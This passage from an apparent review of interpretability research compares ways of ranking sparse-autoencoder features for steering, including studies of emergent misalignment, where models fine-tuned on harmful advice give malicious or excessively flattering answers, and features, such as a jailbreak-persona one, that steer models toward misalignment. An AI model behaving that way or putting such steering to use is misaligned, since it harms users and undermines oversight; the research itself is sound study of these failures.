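|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 | **1.4** |
| Q | 10 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 | **1.4** |

Feature P is above its average and makes the misaligned answer more likely. Feature Q is far above its average, but it makes both answers more likely by the same amount, as a feature for the question's topic might, so its scores cancel. Feature R could change the answer greatly, but it is at its average value, so it contributes nothing on this prompt. Feature S makes the misaligned answer less likely and is unusually low, like the weakened assistant feature. It gets the same score as P, although the two would have to be steered in opposite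 directions.

Two simplifications could distort these scores. First, Dupre la Tour and Mossing project the activation onto the feature's direction instead of using the SAE encoder's value. Directions in a large dictionary overlap, so a feature that is off in the SAE can still receive a score because a similar one is on. Second, they use the plain linear estimate, which they acknowledge saturation can make inaccurate.

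### What each method costs

Exact mean ablation of 2 million features for 70 answers would take 140 million forward passes, even if each pass ablated a feature at all the prompt's tokens together. Attribution needs one forward and one backward pass per answer, or 70 of each. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so attribution takes the equivalent of 210 forward passes, about 670,000 times fewer than exact ablation.

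This leaves out the work of projecting activations and gradients onto 2 million directions. Projecting one vector of 4,096 numbers onto all of them takes about 8 billion multiplications, roughly as many as a model with 8 billion parameters needs to process a token. The total is still far less computation than exact ablation requires.

Attribution doesn't save computation over activation differences, which need only 88 forward passes for 44 prompts and two models. For both rankings, most of the work comes afterwards, when researchers steer with each candidate feature and grade the answers. With one answer per prompt, the first round of steering in Wang and colleagues' study would take 44,000 answers and the second 26,400. A ranking that puts effective features nearer the top reduces this work because researchers can test fewer candidates.

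### Steering with the two lists

Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 features with the largest attribution differences. For comparison, they took the 100 with the largest activation differences between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then steered the misaligned model against each feature and the aligned model towards it, and GPT-5 graded the answers.

For both behaviours and both directions of steering, more features from the attribution list had an effect than from the activation-difference list, and the average change was larger. The text gives no counts or significance tests, so readers have to judge the size of the advantage from the plots. Many of the top features by attribution were also obviously related to misalignment. The vocabulary tokens closest to their directions included "outrage" for the first feature, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for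 the fourth.

Attribution ranked the same feature first for both behaviours. It activates on long, emotionally charged political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme language, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Steering with it also increased each behaviour more than steering with any other feature in either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, since the aligned model showed no misalignment to begin with.

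It is surprising that one feature drives both malice and excessive agreement. The grading may partly explain this, because an over-the-top answer could count as malicious under one set of criteria and as undesirable validation under the other. But attribution ranked the feature first before any steering, so the grading of steered answers can't be the whole explanation. It would also help to know the feature's rank by activation difference. If that was high too, the provocative feature isn't evidence that attribution finds features the older method misses.

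### Two changes at once

The two rankings differ in what they compare as well as in the statistic they use. The activation ranking compares two models, so it picks up everything that fine-tuning changed, including the subject matter and style of the training answers. The attribution ranking compares two answers from one model to the same prompt, which holds most of that constant. The attribution ranking's advantage could come from the gradients, the better-matched comparison, or both.

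| | Two models, same prompts | Two answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | Tested | Not tested |
| Attribution | Not tested | Tested |

The control is to test the two missing combinations, which are attribution between two models and activation differences between paired answers. For the first, which is easier, researchers would multiply each feature's change in activation between the models by its gradient for a misaligned answer, and see whether the new ranking beats the activation difference alone. The second needs more care because the activation differences are exactly zero for every feature on the prompt's tokens. Researchers would have to measure them on the answers' tokens, which changes the tokens examined as well as the ranking method. Apparently nobody has tested either combination for misalignment.

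Guo and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on simpler tasks, such as naming capitals and doing arithmetic, in four models. They kept the model, prompts and SAE the same and varied only the rule for choosing up to ten features, then zeroed the chosen features on new prompts. Zeroing the features chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than zeroing those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. Attribution also produced a larger change than the difference of means in 24 of the 28, but most of the average advantage came from Gemma-2-9B, and Gemma-2-2B showed no average advantage.

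So gradients can help even when the comparison stays the same, though this experiment probably overstates the benefit. Guo and colleagues chose each attribution set to have the largest combined effect, which favours features whose effects are in the same direction. The correlational rules used absolute scores, so they could select features whose effects cancel. The test also measures almost exactly what attribution estimates.

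Ranking features by activation difference does not seem to predict their causal effect even when the models compared are better matched. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on harmful advice and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same domain, which removes changes that come from the domain alone. They took the 200 features with the largest increases in each domain and the 200 with the largest decreases, read descriptions of them, and selected about 30 per model for steering. Of these, 20% caused misalignment, but a feature's rank by activation difference did not correlate with its steering effect. However, all the candidates came from the extremes of the ranking, so they could have missed a weak relationship across the whole dictionary.

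Reading the descriptions made a large difference. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same pool of 200. The table shows each feature's highest misalignment rate under the same 10% limit on incoherence, averaged across features.

| Model | Features chosen by description | Random features from the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
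| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The averages are low because most of the chosen features did nothing, while a few had large effects. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature for jailbreak personas produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. An activation ranking followed by human reading can therefore find powerful features. The gender-bias repair also relied on people, who had to sort the features that attribution had found. Nobody has compared the two rankings with human reading added to both.

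### Steering as the only yardstick

Testing features by steering also favours attribution. Adding $\alpha d_i$ to the activation changes $\log P(C) - \log P(C')$ by about $\alpha$ times the gradient term in the attribution difference. The activation difference does not include this term, so attribution has a built-in advantage for small changes.

Yet steering does not measure quite the same thing as attribution. In the made-up example, adding 1 to each feature would shift the log-ratio by 0.7 for P, 0 for Q, 6 for R and −0.7 for S. Feature R is the best for steering, although it played no part in the original answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend gradients alone for finding features that could cause an answer, and attribution for finding those that did. A later case, on known and unknown entities, returns to how little steering shows about which features a model uses.

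Attribution's built-in advantage shrinks as steering gets stronger. Guo and colleagues checked how often each ranking's top feature was the one with the largest steering effect per unit of change, again in 28 combinations of model and task. Attribution's top feature was the right one in all 28 when they moved each feature by one standard deviation, in 16 when they moved it by its maximum observed value, and in 5 when they moved it by five times that value. Random choice would succeed in about 3, and their two correlational scores succeeded in 1 to 4. Researchers studying misalignment steer strongly and grade newly generated answers, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing's result did not follow automatically from the formula.

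Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested features by blocking them during fine-tuning instead of steering with them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice and added a penalty whenever a selected feature moved beyond its value in the original model in the direction associated with misalignment. If emergent misalignment depends on those features, blocking them should prevent it.

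The researchers started with 500 features with large activation changes, half increases and half decreases, and used steering to choose 20. Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to general prompts were misaligned. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. When they also froze the layers above the blocked one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with hardly any added incoherence, and the model still learned to give the bad financial advice.

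Blocking 20 random features had no effect, and blocking the 20 with the largest activation changes reduced misalignment only partly. Blocking the features chosen by steering reduced it much more, which suggests that steering is a useful measure here as well as a convenient one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test features chosen by attribution. Running the same test on them would show whether attribution's advantage extends beyond steering.

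When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned despite the blocking penalty, even with the later layers frozen. They searched again and found other features in the same layer that could steer the model towards misalignment, and blocking these along with the original 20 kept the rate lower. Longer training can therefore produce misalignment through features other than the original 20.

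## Choosing features to steer generated text

The researchers studying misalignment steered with features to check their findings. Other people steer to make the model write something different, such as text that mentions baseball or refuses a harmful request. For them, a feature is good if amplifying it produces that text, even if the unedited model doesn't use the feature in the same way.

Researchers usually read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, describe what they have in common, and steer with the feature whose description fits the target concept. Language models often write these descriptions, and the website Neuronpedia publishes them for many dictionaries. Another common approach is contrastive selection. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) cites eight works from 2025 that build steering directions from two contrasting sets of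 texts. Both approaches choose features based on when they activate.

### A benchmark for steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE features with other ways of steering Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each test pairs a concept with one SAE feature, whose description supplied the concept. The model answers ordinary instructions while the researchers steer it, and a second model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and is fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

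$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The maximum score is 2. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a model that only repeats the concept's name scores zero.

At layers 20 and 31 of the larger model, steering with SAE features scored 0.191 and 0.140. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075 and 1.072, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, scored 0.602 and 0.580.

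Choosing features that correlated better with a concept did not improve steering. In a second version, the researchers gave the SAE labelled texts for each concept and chose the feature with the highest AUC for detecting that concept in text. Averaged over both models, this raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. The researchers partly blame inaccurate feature descriptions for the poor steering, but these can't be the whole explanation, because choosing by AUC doesn't rely on the descriptions and did no better.

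### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that the benchmark used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which promote particular tokens, and score each feature separately for each role.

Both scores start from a list $\ell$ of 20 tokens. To get it, the researchers take the feature's decoder direction, treat it as if it were the model's final activation, and keep the 20 tokens that it would score highest. This technique is called the logit lens. They then collect between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and take the most active token from each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the input score is the share of them that also appear in the list:

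$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the largest value that any feature has on that prompt. They find the token in $\ell$ that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and combine its probability $p$ with its rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens:

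$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Since the listed tokens are normally very unlikely after this prompt, $P_{\text{unsteered}}$ is close to zero and one steered run is enough. The rank also hardly matters, because a token with a probability of 0.01 must be among the top 100 of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, so the factor in brackets is at least 0.9996. The output score is therefore effectively the probability of the most likely token on the feature's list.

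A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, which activates on the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its top tokens are forms of "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

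The first example suggests why activating texts can be a poor guide. The feature seems to detect the word "primary", and the model then produces what usually follows it. Arad and colleagues found the same tendency in the few features that score high on both measures. One with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses". Such a feature can fail to steer text towards a concept even when it has a strong effect.

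The researchers scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, which could explain part of this pattern, although many early features did have coherent token lists.

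### What filtering gains

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by steering with the sampled features and counting how many listed tokens appeared in each short continuation. Without a filter, the average was 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference. In later layers alone, the unfiltered average was about 0.8, so roughly a third of the gain comes from avoiding the early layers. The test is also partly circular, because the output score already measures how likely the listed tokens become.

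Their test on *AxBench* is more independent, because the judge checks for the concept rather than particular tokens. The table shows their results alongside scores from the original benchmark.

| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 | Arad and colleagues |
| SAE, at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 | Arad and colleagues |
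| SAE, at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 | Arad and colleagues |
| SAE, at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 | Arad and colleagues |
| SAE, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 | Arad and colleagues |
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 | *AxBench* |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.322 | 0.158 | *AxBench* |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 | *AxBench* |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 | *AxBench* |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement. The strictest filter multiplies the score by 2.9 at layer 20 and 3.4 at layer 31 compared with the original results, but by only 1.9 and 1.2 compared with the researchers' own unfiltered run. The second comparison isolates the effect of filtering because everything else stays the same. It shows that most of the apparent gain at layer 31 was present before filtering.

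Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher because they had to sample new instructions, or because scores from a model judge are unstable. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, unlike the original benchmark. They also averaged in a different order. The benchmark computes a harmonic mean for each answer and then averages over answers, whereas they averaged each rating over a concept's answers and then took the harmonic mean of those averages. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept and 0 for fluency, another gets 0 and 2, and both get 2 for following the instruction. Each answer scores 0 under the benchmark's method. Under theirs, the average ratings are 1, 2 and 1, and the concept scores 1.2. Their method never gives a lower score than the benchmark's, and it gives a higher one whenever some answers rate better on the concept and others on fluency.

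Even the smaller gain may not reflect better steering, because the filter changes which concepts are included in the average. The dataset has one feature per concept, so dropping a feature also drops its concept. For example, if five concepts score 0.6 and five score 0, the average is 0.3, and dropping the five that score 0 doubles it without improving any answer. The paper doesn't report how many concepts remain after each filter, but in the random sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. The LoRA and prompting scores are averages over every concept, so the filtered score of 0.546 covers a selection of easier concepts, while LoRA's 0.602 covers the full list.

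The experiment supports the claim that a single run, which takes little compute, can predict which features will steer well. To show that SAEs can compete with other methods, researchers could score all of the methods on the remaining concepts, or give each concept several candidate features and use the output score to choose among them.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, go some way towards this. They start from the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and look for the feature in Gemma-2-9B whose activity best predicts each tag. Their score is a version of F1, which balances missed posts against false alarms:

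$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. The weight $w$ corrects for how common the tag is. With their settings, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss for a tag on 1% of posts, which favours features that rarely activate on posts without the tag. They then keep the best 50 pairs of tag and feature among those with an output score of at least 0.001.

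The selected features come close to LoRA's published score, although the two were tested on different concepts and layers. They score below prompting, which the researchers ran on the same concepts. The pipeline also keeps only concepts for which it found a good feature. But Jørgensen and Hansen report that even features selected without the output score were surprisingly good at producing their concepts. So a correlational ranking can find features that steer well, at least when it penalises false alarms heavily and can leave out concepts without a close match.

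### Correlating features with success

CorrSteer, the method of Cho and colleagues, ranks features by their correlation with right answers instead of with a concept in the text. Cho and colleagues describe correlation as a way to find candidates and intervention as the test of whether they matter. There are three versions:

- **S** steers with the single feature that correlates best with success.
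- **A** steers with the best feature from every layer at once.
- **P** starts from A's features and keeps those that improve results on validation data when the researchers steer with them.

The table gives percentage scores for Gemma-2-2B. MMLU tests general knowledge, the ambiguous part of BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it, HarmBench tests refusal of harmful requests, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The ± figures are standard deviations over repeated runs.

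| Method | MMLU | BBQ, ambiguous | HarmBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.2 | 59.5 | 46.6 ± 2.8 | 54.4 ± 0.4 |
| CorrSteer-S | 53.0 | 62.4 | 46.6 ± 0.8 | 53.6 ± 0.7 |
| CorrSteer-A | 55.5 | 62.1 | 73.8 ± 8.8 | 40.3 ± 24.4 |
| CorrSteer-P | 54.7 | 66.0 | 66.1 ± 20.2 | 53.1 ± 0.7 |
| Selection by mutual information | 55.0 | 64.8 | 65.4 ± 14.3 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning | 55.8 | not reported | not reported | 47.0 ± 0.3 |

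The paper's main results, gains of 3.3 points on MMLU and 27.1 on HarmBench, come from version A, which has no intervention test. Correlation was enough to pick features that improved scores on both benchmarks. Control runs with shuffled labels and with random features showed that the improvement depended on which features were selected.

The test does protect against harm. On GSM8K, version A lowered the average score by 14 points and made results vary greatly between runs, while version P lost only about one point. Version P was also best on the ambiguous BBQ questions, where it kept 7 of 25 features, and best overall on Llama-3.1-8B. The HarmBench results are too variable to separate A from P, as expected with 108 test prompts.

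Steering did less unintended harm than fine-tuning. Of the MMLU answers that version A changed, 21% went from right to wrong, compared with 41% for fine-tuning, and the two methods had nearly the same accuracy.

Features selected on MMLU raised the ambiguous BBQ score to 64.0%, compared with 62.1% for features selected on BBQ itself. Cho and colleagues take transfer between the two tasks as a sign of general question-answering ability. But both tasks are multiple-choice, and many of the selected features concern structured output, so some of the improvement may come from features that help the model give a valid option. Either way, steering with them can improve answers, but these gains don't show that the features explain how the model knows the answer or avoids a stereotype.

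### Other ways to rank features

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to improve on statistical ranking. When Zhang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B with one feature at a time, a few single features corrected more answers than the whole set selected by mutual information. In layer 30, the most useful feature ranked fairly low. They therefore record which other features each candidate switches on when amplified, and keep the ones that many candidates switch on. This left eight features in Gemma-2-9B, whereas the older approach can need more than 50 in one layer. Across three models, accuracy was on average 18% higher than with the best method that steers many features. Some of that gain could come from steering strength, because they steer their small set harder.

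Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, built 32 feature sets, each combining the 50 top-ranked features with 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100. This is weak evidence against the ranking, since the best of 32 similar sets will often beat the top 100 by chance. They suggest that good features rank low because an SAE may split one concept into several similar features, some of which are rarely active and so get poor scores. Their method therefore replaces part of the top-ranked set with features whose directions are close to those of the highest-ranked ones.

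They tested this with four statistical rankings, two models and three tasks. The success rate rose in all 24 combinations, but by only 1.4 points on average and never by more than 4.5. Most of the improvement came from the plain rankings. In Llama-2-7B, all four increased how often the model followed a document that contradicted its training, from 38% to between 68% and 70%.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) try to predict a feature's effect from the dictionary alone. For each feature, they measured the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points, and compared it with how closely the feature's direction resembles those of its 50 nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions tended to need less steering. The rank correlation was −0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.288 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared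 in the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B. Crowding therefore helps rank features by the steering strength they need, but doesn't predict the strength itself. The features had already been selected by contrast and by a version of the output score, so geometry only supplemented those methods.

Steering results are harder to interpret when feature directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding $\alpha$ times the first also adds about $\alpha c$ along the second. A feature in a crowded region may therefore be easy to steer with because adding it also shifts the activation along neighbouring features. In that case, any refusal that steering produces is partly due to those neighbours.

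The largest test of whether more interpretable dictionaries are better for steering is *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three models. They had a language model describe each feature, then measured interpretability by how well the model could use the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. They scored steering with the method from *AxBench*. The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of 0.298, which means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. These scores are averages for whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether the more interpretable features within a dictionary are better for steering.

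Wang, Hu and colleagues also ranked features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its likeliest next token, whatever that token is:

$$\Delta C = \log p_{\text{base}} - \log p_{\text{steered}}$$

Here each $p$ is the probability of the likeliest token in that run. Features with large changes in either direction count as promising.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
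|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average advantage of 52.52% over the output score, but the scores in its table give advantages of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. The researchers also tried several subsets of features for each SAE, some with only a handful of features, and kept the one that steered best. Choosing the subset after seeing the scores inflates the result, and it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain on new features. As in the study by Arad and colleagues, selection also removes the rejected features' concepts.

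### Amplified effects and ordinary effects

An output score measures what a feature can do when amplified, which may be very different from what it does in ordinary runs. Suppose a later part of the model adds $\max(0, f - 10)$ to the score of the word "hair", and the feature's value $f$ never exceeds 5 on ordinary text. Setting the feature to zero would change nothing on ordinary text, but raising it to 50 would add 40 to the score of "hair". The feature would get a high output score although the model never uses it to write about hair.

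A feature may also matter a great deal and still get a low output score. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text promotes a different word each time. It has no fixed list of tokens to promote after "In my experience," so its output score would be near zero.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how common such varying effects are. They took features that were active in many texts, removed each one at its ordinary value, and recorded the change in the scores of the next token. For feature $j$ in text $c$, the effect is

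$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi\big(\hat{x}^{(c)} \text{ without } j\big) - \phi\big(\hat{x}^{(c)}\big)$$

where $\hat{x}^{(c)}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\phi$ is the rest of the model. Both runs use the reconstruction, so its error doesn't count towards the effect.

Few features changed the scores in one consistent direction. Features linked to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly orderly effects, though usually spread over several directions. The effects scattered widely for features linked to copying or to rules given in the prompt, but each task and dictionary had only 4 to 78 of these features, so this result rests on small samples. All the dictionaries come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, in the middle of the model, where Arad and colleagues found that output scores are usually low. Features in later layers may well be more consistent.

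An output score comes from a single prompt, so it can't detect this variation between texts. It also uses a single steering strength, though a vector's effect can change with strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find one vector $v$ that steers a model for four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Adding $\alpha_1 v$ steers for the first task alone, $\alpha_2 v$ for the second, and so on. Naming the vector after its effect at one strength would misdescribe its effect at the other three.

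Hewitt built this vector to behave oddly, and SAE features may not behave the same way. He sees no reason to call SAE directions more natural, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define it. The experiment shows that such directions exist, but not that they are common among SAE features. In the two examples from Arad and colleagues, stronger steering made the text repetitive without changing its subject. Testing a large sample of SAE features at many strengths would show how often stronger steering changes the kind of effect a feature has. A later case, on known and unknown entities, covers tests that keep features at values they take naturally.

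In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer a model toward a different task, but whose sum steers it toward an unrelated third task. Testing features one at a time therefore does not reliably predict their combined effect. This matters for methods such as CorrSteer-A, which adds a feature in every layer. On GSM8K, its best single feature lowered the model's score by less than a point, while the full set lowered it by 14 points.

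## Features that separate reasoning text from other text

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long working before they answer, with many phrases like "wait" and "let me check". Several teams have looked for the features behind this working by comparing reasoning text with other text, and have cited steering results as support. Ma and colleagues instead edited the text and measured how the features responded. Inserting a few words was enough to raise the activation of many supposed reasoning features.

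### How a dataset builds a confound into a ranking

Suppose a researcher compares reasoning texts with web pages. Feature W is 1 if a text contains the word "wait" and 0 otherwise. It is on in 80% of the reasoning texts and 5% of the web pages. Feature R responds to the reasoning itself but misses some of it, so it is on in 60% of the reasoning texts and 5% of the web pages. Cohen's $d$ is 2.3 for W and 1.5 for R, so W ranks higher even though it only detects a word.

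As in the toy model, the researcher would need texts that contain "wait" but no reasoning, such as a story about people who wait for a bus. If "wait" were equally common in both sets, W's score would fall to zero and R's would stay the same.

The ranking also depends on the choice of reasoning text. Ma and colleagues ranked features in two Gemma-3 models using two reasoning datasets, one of worked mathematics problems (s1K) and one of general questions with written-out reasoning (General Inquiry). They compared both with the same sample of the Pile, which is mostly web text. Depending on the model and layer, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both datasets. Mathematics and general questions may call for different kinds of reasoning, but the small overlap could also mean that the features respond to each dataset's subject and style.

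### Reasoning words and labelled sentences

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from the words themselves. They compared DeepSeek-R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words and phrases typical of the model: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They then scored the 65,536 features of an SAE trained on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

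$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\neg R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\neg R}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{R}$ is the feature's average value near a reasoning word, from two tokens before it to three after, and $\mu_i^{\neg R}$ is its average everywhere else. The factor $H_i$ is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one. This penalises a feature that detects only "wait", but a feature that detects all ten words can still score well even if it responds to nothing else about reasoning.

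The researchers read examples for the top 200 features and kept 46 that seemed to mark uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered the model with each of these on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points. They then tested the best nine, plus one that shortened the answers, on two more benchmarks. The table shows four of these ten features, with accuracy in percent and average length in thousands of tokens.

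| Feature | AIME 2024 | Length | MATH-500 | Length | GPQA Diamond | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3 | 12.4 | 93.2 | 3.9 | 50.0 | 7.9 |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 14.7 | 95.4 | 4.1 | 52.0 | 8.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 14.1 | 94.0 | 4.7 | 51.0 | 9.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 12.0 | 95.0 | 3.6 | 53.0 | 7.5 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 11.1 | 93.0 | 3.4 | 46.5 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline results are a 13.4-point gain on AIME and 18.5% longer reasoning, but they come from different features. Feature 61104 produced the gain and made the reasoning slightly shorter on all three benchmarks. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to four of them. The MATH-500 scores are biased towards features that the researchers had picked using MATH-500. The paper's table has no results for random features.

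Galichin and colleagues also checked when the features appear. None of the 46 had a close match in an SAE trained on the base model, but 51% to 60% had one after they fine-tuned that SAE on both the reasoning model and reasoning text. The features therefore seem to come from reasoning training, though a feature that detects phrases that DeepSeek-R1 uses often could appear in the same way.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used a better-matched contrast in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They had GPT-4o label passages in the reasoning of distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty. For each label, they subtracted the average activation over the whole dataset from the average over the labelled passages, which gave a difference-of-means direction rather than an SAE feature. Both averages come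 from reasoning text, so the subject and general style largely cancel. They chose the layer using attribution patching and avoided early layers where the directions resembled the vectors of particular tokens.

On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction produced more backtracking and subtracting it produced less. The other directions had similar effects on their own behaviours. But this test measures only how often the behaviour appears in the text, not whether the answers improve. If GPT-4o tends to label a passage as backtracking because it opens with "Wait", a direction that only makes the model write "Wait" would pass the test.

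### Inserting trigger words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a "genuine reasoning feature". It must activate reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, stay inactive when other text merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its content.

The selected features were the 100 with the largest Cohen's $d$ between reasoning and web text, measured on 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each source. These passages are short for reasoning text, which may favour features that respond to local phrasing. The average $d$ of the selected features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 in the main experiments.

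To test the second condition, they found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted them into web text. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering three through the passage, or inserting two common pairs of tokens. They compared 500 edited passages with 500 unedited ones and classified each feature by the largest $d$ from any of the eight methods. The table gives the percentage of candidates in each class, combined across layers and datasets.

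| Model | Token-driven ($d \ge 0.8$) | Partially (0.5–0.8) | Weakly (0.2–0.5) | Context-dependent (below 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.2 | 12.3 | 17.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.3 | 11.2 | 18.5 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.5 | 13.0 | 19.5 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 17.5 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 4.0 | 9.5 | 33.6 | 52.9 |

The paper covers 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking score. It reports that in the 14 main configurations, inserted tokens activated 45% to 90% of the features, counting all three token-driven classes. Across all 22, the range was 43% to 96%, with the highest figures from two runs that ranked features by AUC or by how often they activate. Ranking by these scores therefore did not remove the confound.

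"Activated" is a strong word for the weaker classes. If the values are normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.2 means that an edited passage has a higher value than an unedited one about 56% of the time, and a $d$ of 0.8 means about 71%. Taking the best of eight methods favors a high $d$, but chance can't explain much of the result, because random variation in $d$ is only about 0.06 with 500 passages on each side. A more serious problem is that the comparison passages had no insertions. Inserting three unrelated words into them would show how much of the shift comes from the chosen tokens and how much from disturbing the text.

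For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on s1K, inserting three tokens into web text raised the average feature activation from 416.5 to 549.8. The average on reasoning text was 558.3, so the insertion closed 94% of the gap. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5 but was 144.2 on reasoning text, so the insertion closed only 36% of that gap. A few features with very large values probably dominate the average.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

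Features in the last column of the table might respond to reasoning, or to patterns longer than a few tokens. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these features per configuration and gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and the passages that activated it most. Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature detects. It then wrote five texts that fit the pattern but contained no reasoning, and five that paraphrased the reasoning passages while avoiding the pattern.

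A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on the original passages, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini continued for up to ten rounds, or until it had three counterexamples of each kind, and then classified the feature.

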